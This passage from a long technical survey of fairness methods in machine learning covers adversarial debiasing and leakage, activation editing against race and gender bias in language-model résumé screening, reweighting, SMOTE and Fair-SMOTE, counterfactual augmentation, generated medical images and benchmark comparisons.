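These averages overstate the benefit, because nine of the 23 datasets come from one survey of 1,885 people about their use of different drugs. Across those nine, leaving out ethnicity raised the average demographic parity ratio from 0.42 to 0.75. Across the other 14, leaving out the attribute raised the ratio only from 0.67 to 0.69, though the gains on the other fairness measures were larger.

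The F1 scores also look suspiciously high. On Census Income, the average was 0.98 without the attribute, although Zhang and colleagues reached only 86% accuracy on essentially the same task. Information about the outcome may have entered the features. The study also included no models without adversarial debiasing for comparison, so it cannot establish whether the method helped.

In theory, extra information should not make the best possible predictor worse, because training could always produce a predictor that doesn't use it. If the results are sound, the likely reason is that the best predictor is hard to find. A developer can easily try both versions.

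Results also depend on how the training data were sampled. *The Effect of Adversarial Debiasing on Model Performance* (2023) varied the sampling bias and the outcome distribution in simulated data. Adversarial debiasing significantly improved performance in some scenarios, reduced it in others and made no significant difference in the rest. This fits Blum and Stangl's result that a fairness constraint can recover accuracy lost to some kinds of biased data but not to others.

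### Information that the adversary misses

A representation may still contain the protected attribute even when an adversary does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg tested this with Twitter messages. In one experiment, a model predicted whether a message was positive or negative while an adversary predicted the writer's race, which the researchers inferred from dialect. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

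The encoder's representations still contained some information about race after training, even though the adversary's 49.0% accuracy suggested that none remained. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, called an attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it identified race correctly 56.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 59.7% on messages that were not used to train the encoder.

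The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes:

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no debiasing | Attacker, after debiasing | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

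Adversarial training removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. A likely reason is that the encoder and adversary change together. The encoder may only have to rearrange the information faster than the adversary can adapt, whereas the attacker is trained on an encoder that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg also found evidence that rare words contributed. A word that appears only a few times in training produces few corrections, so it can remain a strong clue to the writer's group.

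They tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the model could not learn its main task, and a λ of 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%. No method removed all the information in every setting, so they recommend checking a debiased model with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. Dang and colleagues relied on the adversary trained with the model, so their student models may have contained more information about sex than that adversary detected.

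Later work has found the same problem. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a newly trained logistic regression recovered considerable information about attributes that adversarial training should have suppressed. Simple classifiers can also miss protected information that remains. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a different method to separate this information from the rest of a representation. A linear classifier was less able to recover the attribute from the supposedly fair part, but a small neural network still recovered it in every setting.

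CVs are especially hard to clean because a person's word choice can be a proxy for gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine pre-trained embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. A classifier identified gender correctly at least 97% of the time from the original biographies, and 75% to 80% of the time after names, pronouns and titles were removed.

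The researchers then trained models on hiring scores deliberately biased by gender, since employers rarely have unbiased scores. Gradient reversal improved fairness mainly when the biographies still contained explicit references to gender. They concluded that gradient reversal can complement cleaning the text but not replace it.

A representation may contain a person's gender without the classifier using it, so leakage does not prove that a decision is unfair. Anyone with the decisions and group labels can compare selection rates directly. Leakage matters more when a developer shares a representation for others to build on, because a new model could use the gender information even if the first did not. It also matters when a company claims to have deleted the attribute, since an adversary's failure to recover it is weak evidence for that claim.

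### Removing group directions from language models

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to read résumés without training their own predictor. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such models discriminate by race or gender, and whether a change inside the model could prevent it. The study took 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates. Each model had to decide whether to interview each candidate, so any difference in its decisions on otherwise identical résumés must have come from the name.

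All the models received one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simple test, these instructions kept bias close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For instance, the difference by race for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

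Asking the models to explain their reasoning sometimes removed the bias, but the bias returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. The explanations did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have been enough to eliminate the bias, because models also favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges.

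The researchers' alternative was to edit the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic examples that differ by race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to obtain a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
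4. As the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the groups' averages along u were 4 and 10, for example, the method would set every activation's position along u to 7 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every word fragment in every layer. Unlike adversarial debiasing, the method requires no retraining. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint was simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

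Bias usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including when a candidate's college signaled race. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan (2025) reduced racial bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. The new method worked on real résumés even though its directions came from synthetic examples.

The performance cost varied between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed as follows:

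| MMLU score | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-2 27B | Gemma-3 27B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79.92% | 75.67% | 77.29% | 73.19% |
| After | 79.82% | 75.19% | 76.18% | 69.48% |
| Loss in points | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 3.71 |

MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses employees, and the résumés had no record of who would have done the job well, so the effect on hiring accuracy is unknown. The test also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders. Editing activations requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers tested the method only on open models. An employer using a commercial model would usually have to rely on the developer to make the edits.

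Later studies broadly agree on the direction of the bias but not its size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Every model from 2024 onwards showed either no significant racial gap or one of 0.4 to 3.0 points favouring Black candidates. These gaps are much smaller than the largest that Karvonen and Marks found, which may be because the prompts differed as well as the models.

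*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a similar test with 111 résumés to study what happens inside the models. Strengthening or weakening an internal direction linked to expertise changed their hiring decisions. The paper also concluded that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions a model represents internally. Distinctions that a simple test misses could begin to affect decisions when an employer changes the prompt, as may have happened when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

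Removing the directions for race and gender may also leave other biases in place. Across 29 models, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found an advantage for female and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled candidates. Training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably amplified both effects. An employer would have to identify and test a separate direction for disability.

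Edits can also have unwanted effects on other tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognising demographic information in names. But on tasks about education, switching off features chosen in the same way increased bias overall.

Leakage is a problem here too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of switching the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Before any change, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time. With the three standard methods, this rose to between 89% and 99%, probably because a consistent edit leaves a trace. The paper's own method reduced recovery to 63%, but accuracy in identifying a person's profession, which an employer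 would want to keep, fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. Karvonen and Marks move both groups to a midpoint instead of swapping them, so their method may leave less of a trace, but they did not test this with a newly trained classifier.

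## Experiments with reweighting, augmentation and synthetic data

Developers can also try to remove bias from the training data and then train an ordinary model on the result. This avoids the instability of training a predictor against an adversary, and it works with almost any type of model. Reweighting changes only how much each real record counts, while augmentation and synthetic data add artificial records.

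### Reweighting

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example this weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Suppose Group A has 60 people, 30 with a positive label, and Group B has 40 people, 10 with a positive label. Overall, 40% are positive, so positive members of Group A would make up 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the data if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 24/30 = 0.8.

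| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| A, negative | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B, positive | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| B, negative | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted positive rate is now 40% in both groups (24 of 60 and 16 of 40). Training multiplies each example's loss by its weight, so a mistake about a positive member of Group B adds twice as much to the total loss as a mistake of the same size about a negative member.

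For training algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and delete examples in the same proportions. One version, preferential sampling, duplicates and deletes borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have determined their labels. A more intrusive method, "massaging", changes the labels. In the example, it would switch six members of Group B from negative to positive and six of Group A from positive to negative, which would also give both groups a positive rate of 40%.

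The weights depend only on the four counts, so the method does the same thing whatever caused the original gap. Kamiran and Calders describe several possible causes. Companies in an employment bureau's records may have favoured white men for senior posts. In a hospital survey, one interviewer may diagnose anxiety more readily than the others. In a bank's data, ethnicity may predict default because it correlates with whether a borrower's family can help with repayments, which the bank cannot observe.

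In the bank's case, the two groups do repay at different rates. If 50% of Group A and 25% of Group B would repay, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to underestimate repayment in Group A and overestimate it in Group B. Kamiran and Calders accept this loss of accuracy because they consider it unacceptable for a bank to use ethnicity as a stand-in for family support, even if it is profitable.

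Blum and Stangl showed that reweighting can correct for some random labelling errors, but errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. If a loan officer rejected everyone with a career break, none of the ten positive members of Group B will have had one, so giving those ten more weight will not help the model learn that people with career breaks repay.

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Adult census data, measuring accuracy on unaltered records. A decision tree predicted high incomes with 86.1% accuracy and a gap of 16.5 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points and accuracy to 84.3%. Reweighting also kept accuracy high, but balanced accuracy and fairness less well overall. It equalizes the groups' weighted rates of high income in the training data, but the model's selection rates can still differ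 because features such as occupation differ between the groups. Reweighting is simple and leaves every record intact, and Amsterdam used it in its Smart Check welfare pilot.

### Interpolated records: SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE

If a dataset has few positive cases, a developer can duplicate them, but *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) warns that the model may then overfit, which means that it memorises those cases instead of learning a general pattern. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), introduced in 2002, creates new cases instead. It picks a record xᵢ from the rarer class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in that class, xⱼ, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

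x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Suppose one applicant is 40 and earns €30,000, and another is 50 and earns €36,000. With λ = 0.5, SMOTE creates a 45-year-old who earns €33,000. That applicant is plausible, but interpolating the number of children in the same way could produce an applicant with 1.5 children. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), SMOTE can create physically impossible combinations in medical records by interpolating between categories or between laboratory values that must be consistent with each other.

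SMOTE balances the classes without accounting for group, which can widen the gap between groups. In the Adult data, 24% of people have a high income. Men make up 86% of those high earners and 60% of everyone else. A sample of 1,000 people would therefore have about 206 men and 34 women with high incomes, and 456 men and 304 women without. To balance the classes, SMOTE would raise the number of high earners from 240 to 760. If the synthetic high earners were also 86% male, the share of men with high incomes would rise from 31% to 59% and the share of women from 10% to 26%, widening the gap from 21 percentage points to 33.

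Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, proposed Fair-SMOTE to prevent this. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data by both label and protected attribute, for example into women with high incomes, women with low incomes, and the same for men.
2. Add synthetic records to every subgroup until it is as large as the largest. Each new record combines a real record with its two nearest neighbours in the same subgroup.
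3. Train a simple model, then switch the protected attribute in every record and see whether the prediction changes.
4. Delete the records for which it did, and train the final model on the rest.

The results for men and women in the Adult data show how much the choice of model matters:

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
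|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | 83% | 69% | 42% | 21 points | 24 points |
| Logistic regression, SMOTE | 70% | 49% | 70% | 33 points | 37 points |
| Logistic regression, Fair-SMOTE | 73% | 51% | 71% | 3 points | 2 points |
| Random forest, original | 83% | 72% | 51% | 17 points | 17 points |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 83% | 71% | 61% | 16 points | 16 points |
| Random forest, Fair-SMOTE | 78% | 53% | 69% | 10 points | 4 points |

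SMOTE made logistic regression much less fair but hardly affected the gaps for the random forest. Fair-SMOTE narrowed both gaps for both models. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that developers can have fairness without giving up performance, but this depends on measuring performance by the true positive rate and F1, which combines that rate with precision (positive predictive value). Accuracy fell by 10 points for logistic regression and 5 for the random forest, and almost half of the people the adjusted models classed as high earners were not high earners.

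Those errors are a predictable result of the balancing. Fair-SMOTE trains the model on data in which half of the women have high incomes, although the real share is about 10%. In the sample of 1,000, it would have to increase the number of high-earning women from 34 to 456, so more than nine in ten of them would be synthetic.

The deletion step may also remove records whose labels are correct. When Chakraborty and colleagues switched the recorded sex in the Adult data, they deleted 11% of the records and described them as having biased labels. But a changed prediction shows only that the model uses sex and that the person was close to the threshold.

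### When synthetic records repeat the sample

All the information in those 456 records about high-earning women comes from the 34 real ones. If none of the 34 is a self-employed farmer, interpolation is unlikely to produce a realistic example of a high-earning one. The extra records can still make the model more likely to predict a high income, but a developer can get the same effect by giving the 34 women more weight or by lowering the threshold.

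Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, proved a formal version of this argument. Their theorem states that adding synthetic cases of a rare class has the same effect as giving that class more weight, plus a distortion that disappears only if the synthetic cases have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. They also tested 91 methods on medical, financial and other tables, comparing each with the best of three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, weighting the classes and adjusting the threshold. The best method typically improved F1 by less than 0.01, and no improvement was statistically significant.

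Hassanat and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual check on synthetic records, which tests whether the nearest real record belongs to the intended class. The real record nearest to an interpolated one is often one of the two it was made from, so the interpolated record is almost certain to pass. They instead generated records from half of the data and compared them with the other half. On three medical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the 91 methods had passed the old check, but none passed the new one.

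Real cases of the rare class failed the new check about as often as the best synthetic ones, so failing it does not necessarily mean that a synthetic patient is unrealistic. The check shows that the classes overlap. If sick and healthy patients have similar measurements and most patients are healthy, a real sick patient's nearest neighbour will often be healthy.

Earlier research had been more favourable to SMOTE, partly because it used weaker models. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe a 2019 comparison on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That comparison did not include strong ensemble models or adjusted thresholds. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, which are stronger models, they found no significant difference in AUC between using SMOTE and leaving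 the data unchanged. Adjusting the threshold balanced true positive and true negative rates better than SMOTE did.

Some reported gains result from a testing error. If a developer creates synthetic records before separating the test set, some of those records will be near-copies of test cases, and the model will seem to predict those cases well. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE make this error. They cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect scores collapsed when the reviewers separated the test set before creating synthetic records.

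Oversampling can also distort predicted probabilities. A model trained on data in which half of borrowers default will overestimate the risk if only 5% really do. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that SMOTE increased the average calibration error by only 0.009 across five datasets. Deleting cases from the common class was far more harmful, raising the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset. Recalibrating the finished model removed up to 66% of the error. Recalibration helped less in the study by Hassanat and colleagues. On datasets with overlapping classes, 86% of their oversampled models remained worse calibrated than the original, even after the best possible simple correction. Liu also tried a more flexible correction, which may account for part of the difference.

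A lender would need the model to be calibrated within each group as well as overall. If Fair-SMOTE made the model overestimate repayment in one group and underestimate it in the other, a single correction for everyone could leave both errors in place.

Most of this evidence concerns rare outcomes, not gaps between groups, so it does not contradict the finding that Fair-SMOTE narrows those gaps. But it suggests that developers should first test whether reweighting or separate thresholds would narrow them as much without synthetic records.

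### Swapping the protected attribute

Counterfactual augmentation copies a record, changes the protected attribute and keeps the label. A developer training a model to read job references might copy "he managed a team of twelve" as "she managed a team of twelve" with the same rating. Unlike interpolation, this adds to the sample the developer's judgement that the rating should not depend on sex.

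Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, compared simple word swaps with rewriting by the language model GPT-4. They used short sentences about people in various occupations, such as one in which a technician tells a customer that he can pay with cash. For the word swaps, they copied the sentences about men and replaced the names and pronouns with female ones. For the rewriting, they instructed GPT-4 to write two new versions of each sentence, changing the gender but keeping the meaning and the label. Software rejected versions with the wrong gender, a changed label or offensive wording, and people checked about 5% of the rest.

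| Training data | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 7.2 points |
| With word swaps | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4 versions | 99.1% | 1.9 points |

Rewriting gave the highest accuracy, but word swaps gave the smallest gap. These results provide little evidence about hiring or lending, because the model had to decide whether a sentence mentioned cash, which a search for the word "cash" would do almost perfectly for both sexes. Karri and Mallireddy present the task as a proxy for screening résumés, but no single word in a résumé determines whether someone is suitable, and people can disagree about the correct label.

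Swaps also leave proxies in place. The Adult data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only the sex column produces women listed as husbands. On a résumé, changing James to Maria leaves the men's rugby team, the years of military service and the writing style unchanged. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys met the same problem when they removed names and pronouns from biographies.

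In a table, a full set of swaps achieves little more than deleting the column. If every record appears once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else the same, sex no longer helps to predict the label, and an ideal model will ignore it. Kamiran and Calders measured what happens when a developer deletes the attribute before training a decision tree:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
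|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | Sex | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Dutch census of 2001 | Sex | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |
| Communities and Crimes | Race | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |

Only in the Dutch census did the gap shrink substantially, and even there half of it remained.

A more thorough swap would also change the proxies, such as James's occupation, working hours and career breaks. The developer would have to guess how these would differ if James had been born a woman, because nobody can observe that. A model trained on poor guesses could learn new stereotypes.

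### Generated medical images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, created entirely new examples. They used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Their method has three stages:

1. Train the diffusion model on images with a known diagnosis from one source, plus any available images without a diagnosis, which may come from elsewhere.
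2. Generate images for each diagnosis, with equal numbers for each group, such as men and women, but keep each disease as common as it was in the original data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on a mixture of real and generated images.

The researchers tried this on slides of lymph node tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They tested the diagnostic models on real images, both from familiar sources and from hospitals or countries that had supplied no labelled training images:

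| Images | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Gap between hospitals 20 points smaller | Accuracy 48.5% higher |
| Chest X-rays | Gap in AUC by race 31.7% smaller | AUC 5.2% higher; gap by sex 44.6% smaller |
| Skin photographs | True positive rate for high-risk conditions 27.3% higher | Same rate 63.5% higher; gap by sex 7.5 times smaller |

The percentages are relative to a model trained without generated images. On the tissue slides, where the percentages are largest, randomly changing the colours of the training images gave most of the benefit, since hospitals stain tissue differently. Adding generated images as well raised accuracy by only another 3.2%.

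The skin result comes from a deliberately severe test, in which the training data included at most 100 labelled images of the less common sex. That sex was over-represented in the unfamiliar Australian test set, so any improvement for it had a large effect on the overall result. The true positive rate for cancers also does not measure how many harmless spots the model classed as dangerous. Duplicating images of the less common sex narrowed the gap slightly.

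Hassanat and colleagues argue that a generator can add information only if it draws on something beyond the labelled sample, such as other data or medical knowledge. The diffusion model in the skin study did this by learning from unlabelled photographs taken in Australia and Colombia as well as from labelled images, which all came from the United States. It could therefore learn how skin, lighting and cameras affect photographs from those places, even though the training set had no doctors' diagnoses for them.

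This cannot fully explain the gains, because the X-ray model improved on images from another institution that the diffusion model had not been trained on. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images also act as regularisation, making a model less likely to rely on accidental details of its training set. Image classifiers may benefit more from this than models trained on tabular data, since an X-ray contains thousands of pixels and many possible shortcuts. Generating equal numbers of men and women with each disease also weakens any association between sex and disease in the training data.

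In an earlier version of the paper, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) asked three dermatologists to assess generated skin images, and the dermatologists considered only half of the images good enough to diagnose. On those, their first diagnosis matched the intended one 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% a larger group of dermatologists achieved on real images. This is good evidence that many of the images show recognisable diseases, but a generator trained on mislabelled images could produce equally recognisable examples of the wrong disease.

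The training set had fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and experts were highly confident of the diagnosis in only five. The diffusion model could generate any number of new melanoma images, but it had learned about the disease largely from those few patients. If none of them had dark skin, the model would have to extrapolate from other diseases and from melanomas on light skin. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may be unable to produce some combinations of disease and group, or may produce incorrect ones that lead the diagnostic model to make wrong predictions with high confidence. They recommend using generated images to supplement further data collection, not replace it.

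Researchers are now applying similar methods to patient records. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, for example, uses a diffusion model to create extra records for predicting which patients will soon return to hospital. The success with images may not carry over to tabular data. Hassanat and colleagues tested five kinds of deep generative model on tables, including a diffusion model, and none beat the simple alternatives. On one dataset with easily separated classes, the best of them reached an F1 of 0.948, compared with 0.950 for class weights.

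### Why balanced data can still produce a biased model

Even a perfectly balanced set of real images may not be enough to prevent bias. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied models that recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and actions in imSitu, another image collection. Women appeared cooking twice as often as men in imSitu, but earlier researchers had found that models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

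To measure such exaggeration, the researchers trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from the correct labels alone, such as "plate" or "cooking", and another to guess it from the model's predictions. Because a model's mistakes affect how much its predictions reveal, they added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model. They called the remaining difference in accuracy between the two classifiers "bias amplification".

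They then deleted images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women:

| Training data | Images | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Bias amplification | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points | 40.1 |
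| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points | 33.9 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After balancing, the correct labels revealed little about gender, but the predictions still revealed a lot, and amplification had not fallen. The models also became less accurate, because balancing had removed 73% of the COCO images and 40% of the imSitu images.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is features that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If women appear with children more often than men do in the rest of the collection, the model will wrongly predict cooking more often for women. To prevent this by balancing, a developer would have to identify and count the children and every other feature that correlates with gender.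 The same could happen if a lender balanced repayment by sex in its records but not by occupation or career breaks.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers predicted gender from the model's detailed scores but from yes-or-no labels in the original data. Scores contain more information, so part of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format. However, this difference was the same before and after balancing, so it does not explain why amplification failed to fall.

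Adversarial debiasing worked better here than balancing. It reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered performance by 1.2 to 2.2 points. It probably worked better because an adversary can penalise any visible clue to gender, including clues the developer has not thought to label.

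## Comparisons of many methods on the same datasets

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried balancing and adversarial debiasing on the same photographs, so a reader can compare the two directly. Results from separate papers are much harder to compare, because the datasets, models and fairness measures usually differ. A benchmark study applies many methods to the same data under the same rules.

### What a shared benchmark adds

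The inventors of a debiasing method know how to tune it well and tend to spend less effort tuning its rivals. Suppose chance varies a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 50 runs will then typically be about 2.2 points above the average. Researchers who try 50 settings of their own method and one of an older method will therefore probably report an improvement, even if the two are equally good. Researchers running a benchmark can prevent this by tuning every method in the same way and then averaging several new runs of each.

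The search should include an ordinary model trained only for accuracy. Otherwise, a debiasing method may seem better only because nobody tuned the ordinary model properly.

### Ordinary training and generic augmentation on images

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image datasets. Four contain photographs of people, two contain skin lesions, and one, Waterbirds, contains birds against land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, one of the datasets of people, the models had to recognise wavy hair, and the researchers compared results for men and women. They tuned the settings separately for each method and dataset and averaged five runs. The work took more than 10,000 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors.

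Some ordinary training choices affected fairness as well as accuracy. Starting from a pretrained model often helped, as did choosing the right optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights. One optimizer worked better on CelebA and another on Fitz17k, a collection of skin images, so a study that uses a single optimizer throughout may accidentally favour some methods.

With good settings, the ordinary model often matched the specialised fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Tan and colleagues also checked whether each method helped or harmed each group, compared with the ordinary model. The table gives the number of test sets, out of seven, with each result:

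| Method | Neither group did worse | Only the disadvantaged group gained | Both groups did worse | Only the advantaged group gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg (penalty on the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations, to the training images regardless of group. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets, though sometimes only slightly (from 86.6% to 86.7% on CelebA). The accuracy gap widened on five of the seven because the better-off group gained more. On FairFace, for instance, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Equalized odds improved on four datasets. Tan and colleagues describe RandAugment as consistently improving parity, but these results support a weaker claim.

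Some apparent improvements disappeared on new data. DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer, left neither group worse off on any of the seven validation sets, but achieved this on only two of the test sets.

The researchers also tested vision-language models, which accept both images and text, without training them further for the task. They asked the models questions such as whether the person in a photograph had wavy hair. Gemma 3 27B classified faces in UTKFace as male or female with 97.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points between racial groups, compared with 92.8% and 2.3 points for the ordinary model. On CelebA, its gap between men and women was also smaller (4.5 points against 6.8), but its accuracy was 74.0% against 86.6%, so both sexes got worse results.

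Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL were not reliably fairer. Across five datasets, the average gap was 2.9 points for the smallest version, 7.7 for the middle one and 3.4 for the largest. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones.

### Levelling down in image and text models

GapReg made both groups worse off on five datasets. This is an extreme form of levelling down, in which even the worse-off group loses.

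Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, had already found the same problem on CelebA. The existing fairness methods they tested, including resampling, an adversarial method and penalties on the gap between groups, all lowered accuracy even for the worse-off group. The papers that introduced such methods had usually reported only overall accuracy and a gap, so readers could think a method had improved accuracy for one group at the other's expense when it had lowered accuracy for both.

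They explain that a large image model can learn its training images almost perfectly. If it makes almost no errors on either group during training, a penalty on the difference in errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the model generalises better to one group than to the other. Making the model less accurate can still shrink that gap, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group.

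Zietlow and colleagues argued that the worse-off group needed more varied training images, and generated some by interpolating between faces, much as SMOTE interpolates between records. With 10,000 real training images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy also rose, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. In another test, RandAugment, a generic augmentation method, raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, and adding the generated faces raised it only to 90.33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from generic augmentation, which agrees with the later benchmark.

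A trade-off returned when people were divided into four groups by sex and correct answer, such as men without the feature in question. Targeting the group with the lowest accuracy raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Levelling down is easier to miss when researchers study combinations of attributes. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) points out that most people then belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so harm to those two groups hardly changes overall accuracy. In their experiments, several popular methods harmed the best-off group, or both groups, and did not consistently improve on a simple model.

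A common measure of fairness is the ratio of the best-off group's true positive rate to the worst-off group's. It favours a model with rates of 60% and 50% (a ratio of 1.2) over one with rates of 95% and 65% (1.46), although both groups would be better off with the second. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the relative gap with the worst-off group's own result. They suggest giving more weight to that result when errors harm some groups more than others or when data about disadvantaged groups are unreliable, and more weight to the relative gap when no group is doing especially badly.

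### Gains and losses in tabular data

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested eight debiasing methods on models trained on tables of personal data. They ran each method 20 times on each of 44 tasks, which combined five datasets, various protected attributes and four kinds of model. In the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, the disadvantaged group usually gained and the advantaged group usually lost.

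The researchers counted how often the change was large, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. It compares every run with debiasing to every run without it, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the rate fell from the share in which it rose. A value of at least 0.428 in either direction counted as large. The shares of tasks with a large change varied by method:

| Measure | Large rise for the disadvantaged group | Large fall for the advantaged group |
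|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks | 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks |
| True positive rate | 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks | 25.0% to 62.5% of tasks |

These percentages describe how often large changes occurred, not how many people they affected. A change of half a percentage point can count as large if it happens in nearly every run. The average rates give a better idea of the size:

| Method | Selection rate, advantaged | Selection rate, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
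|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
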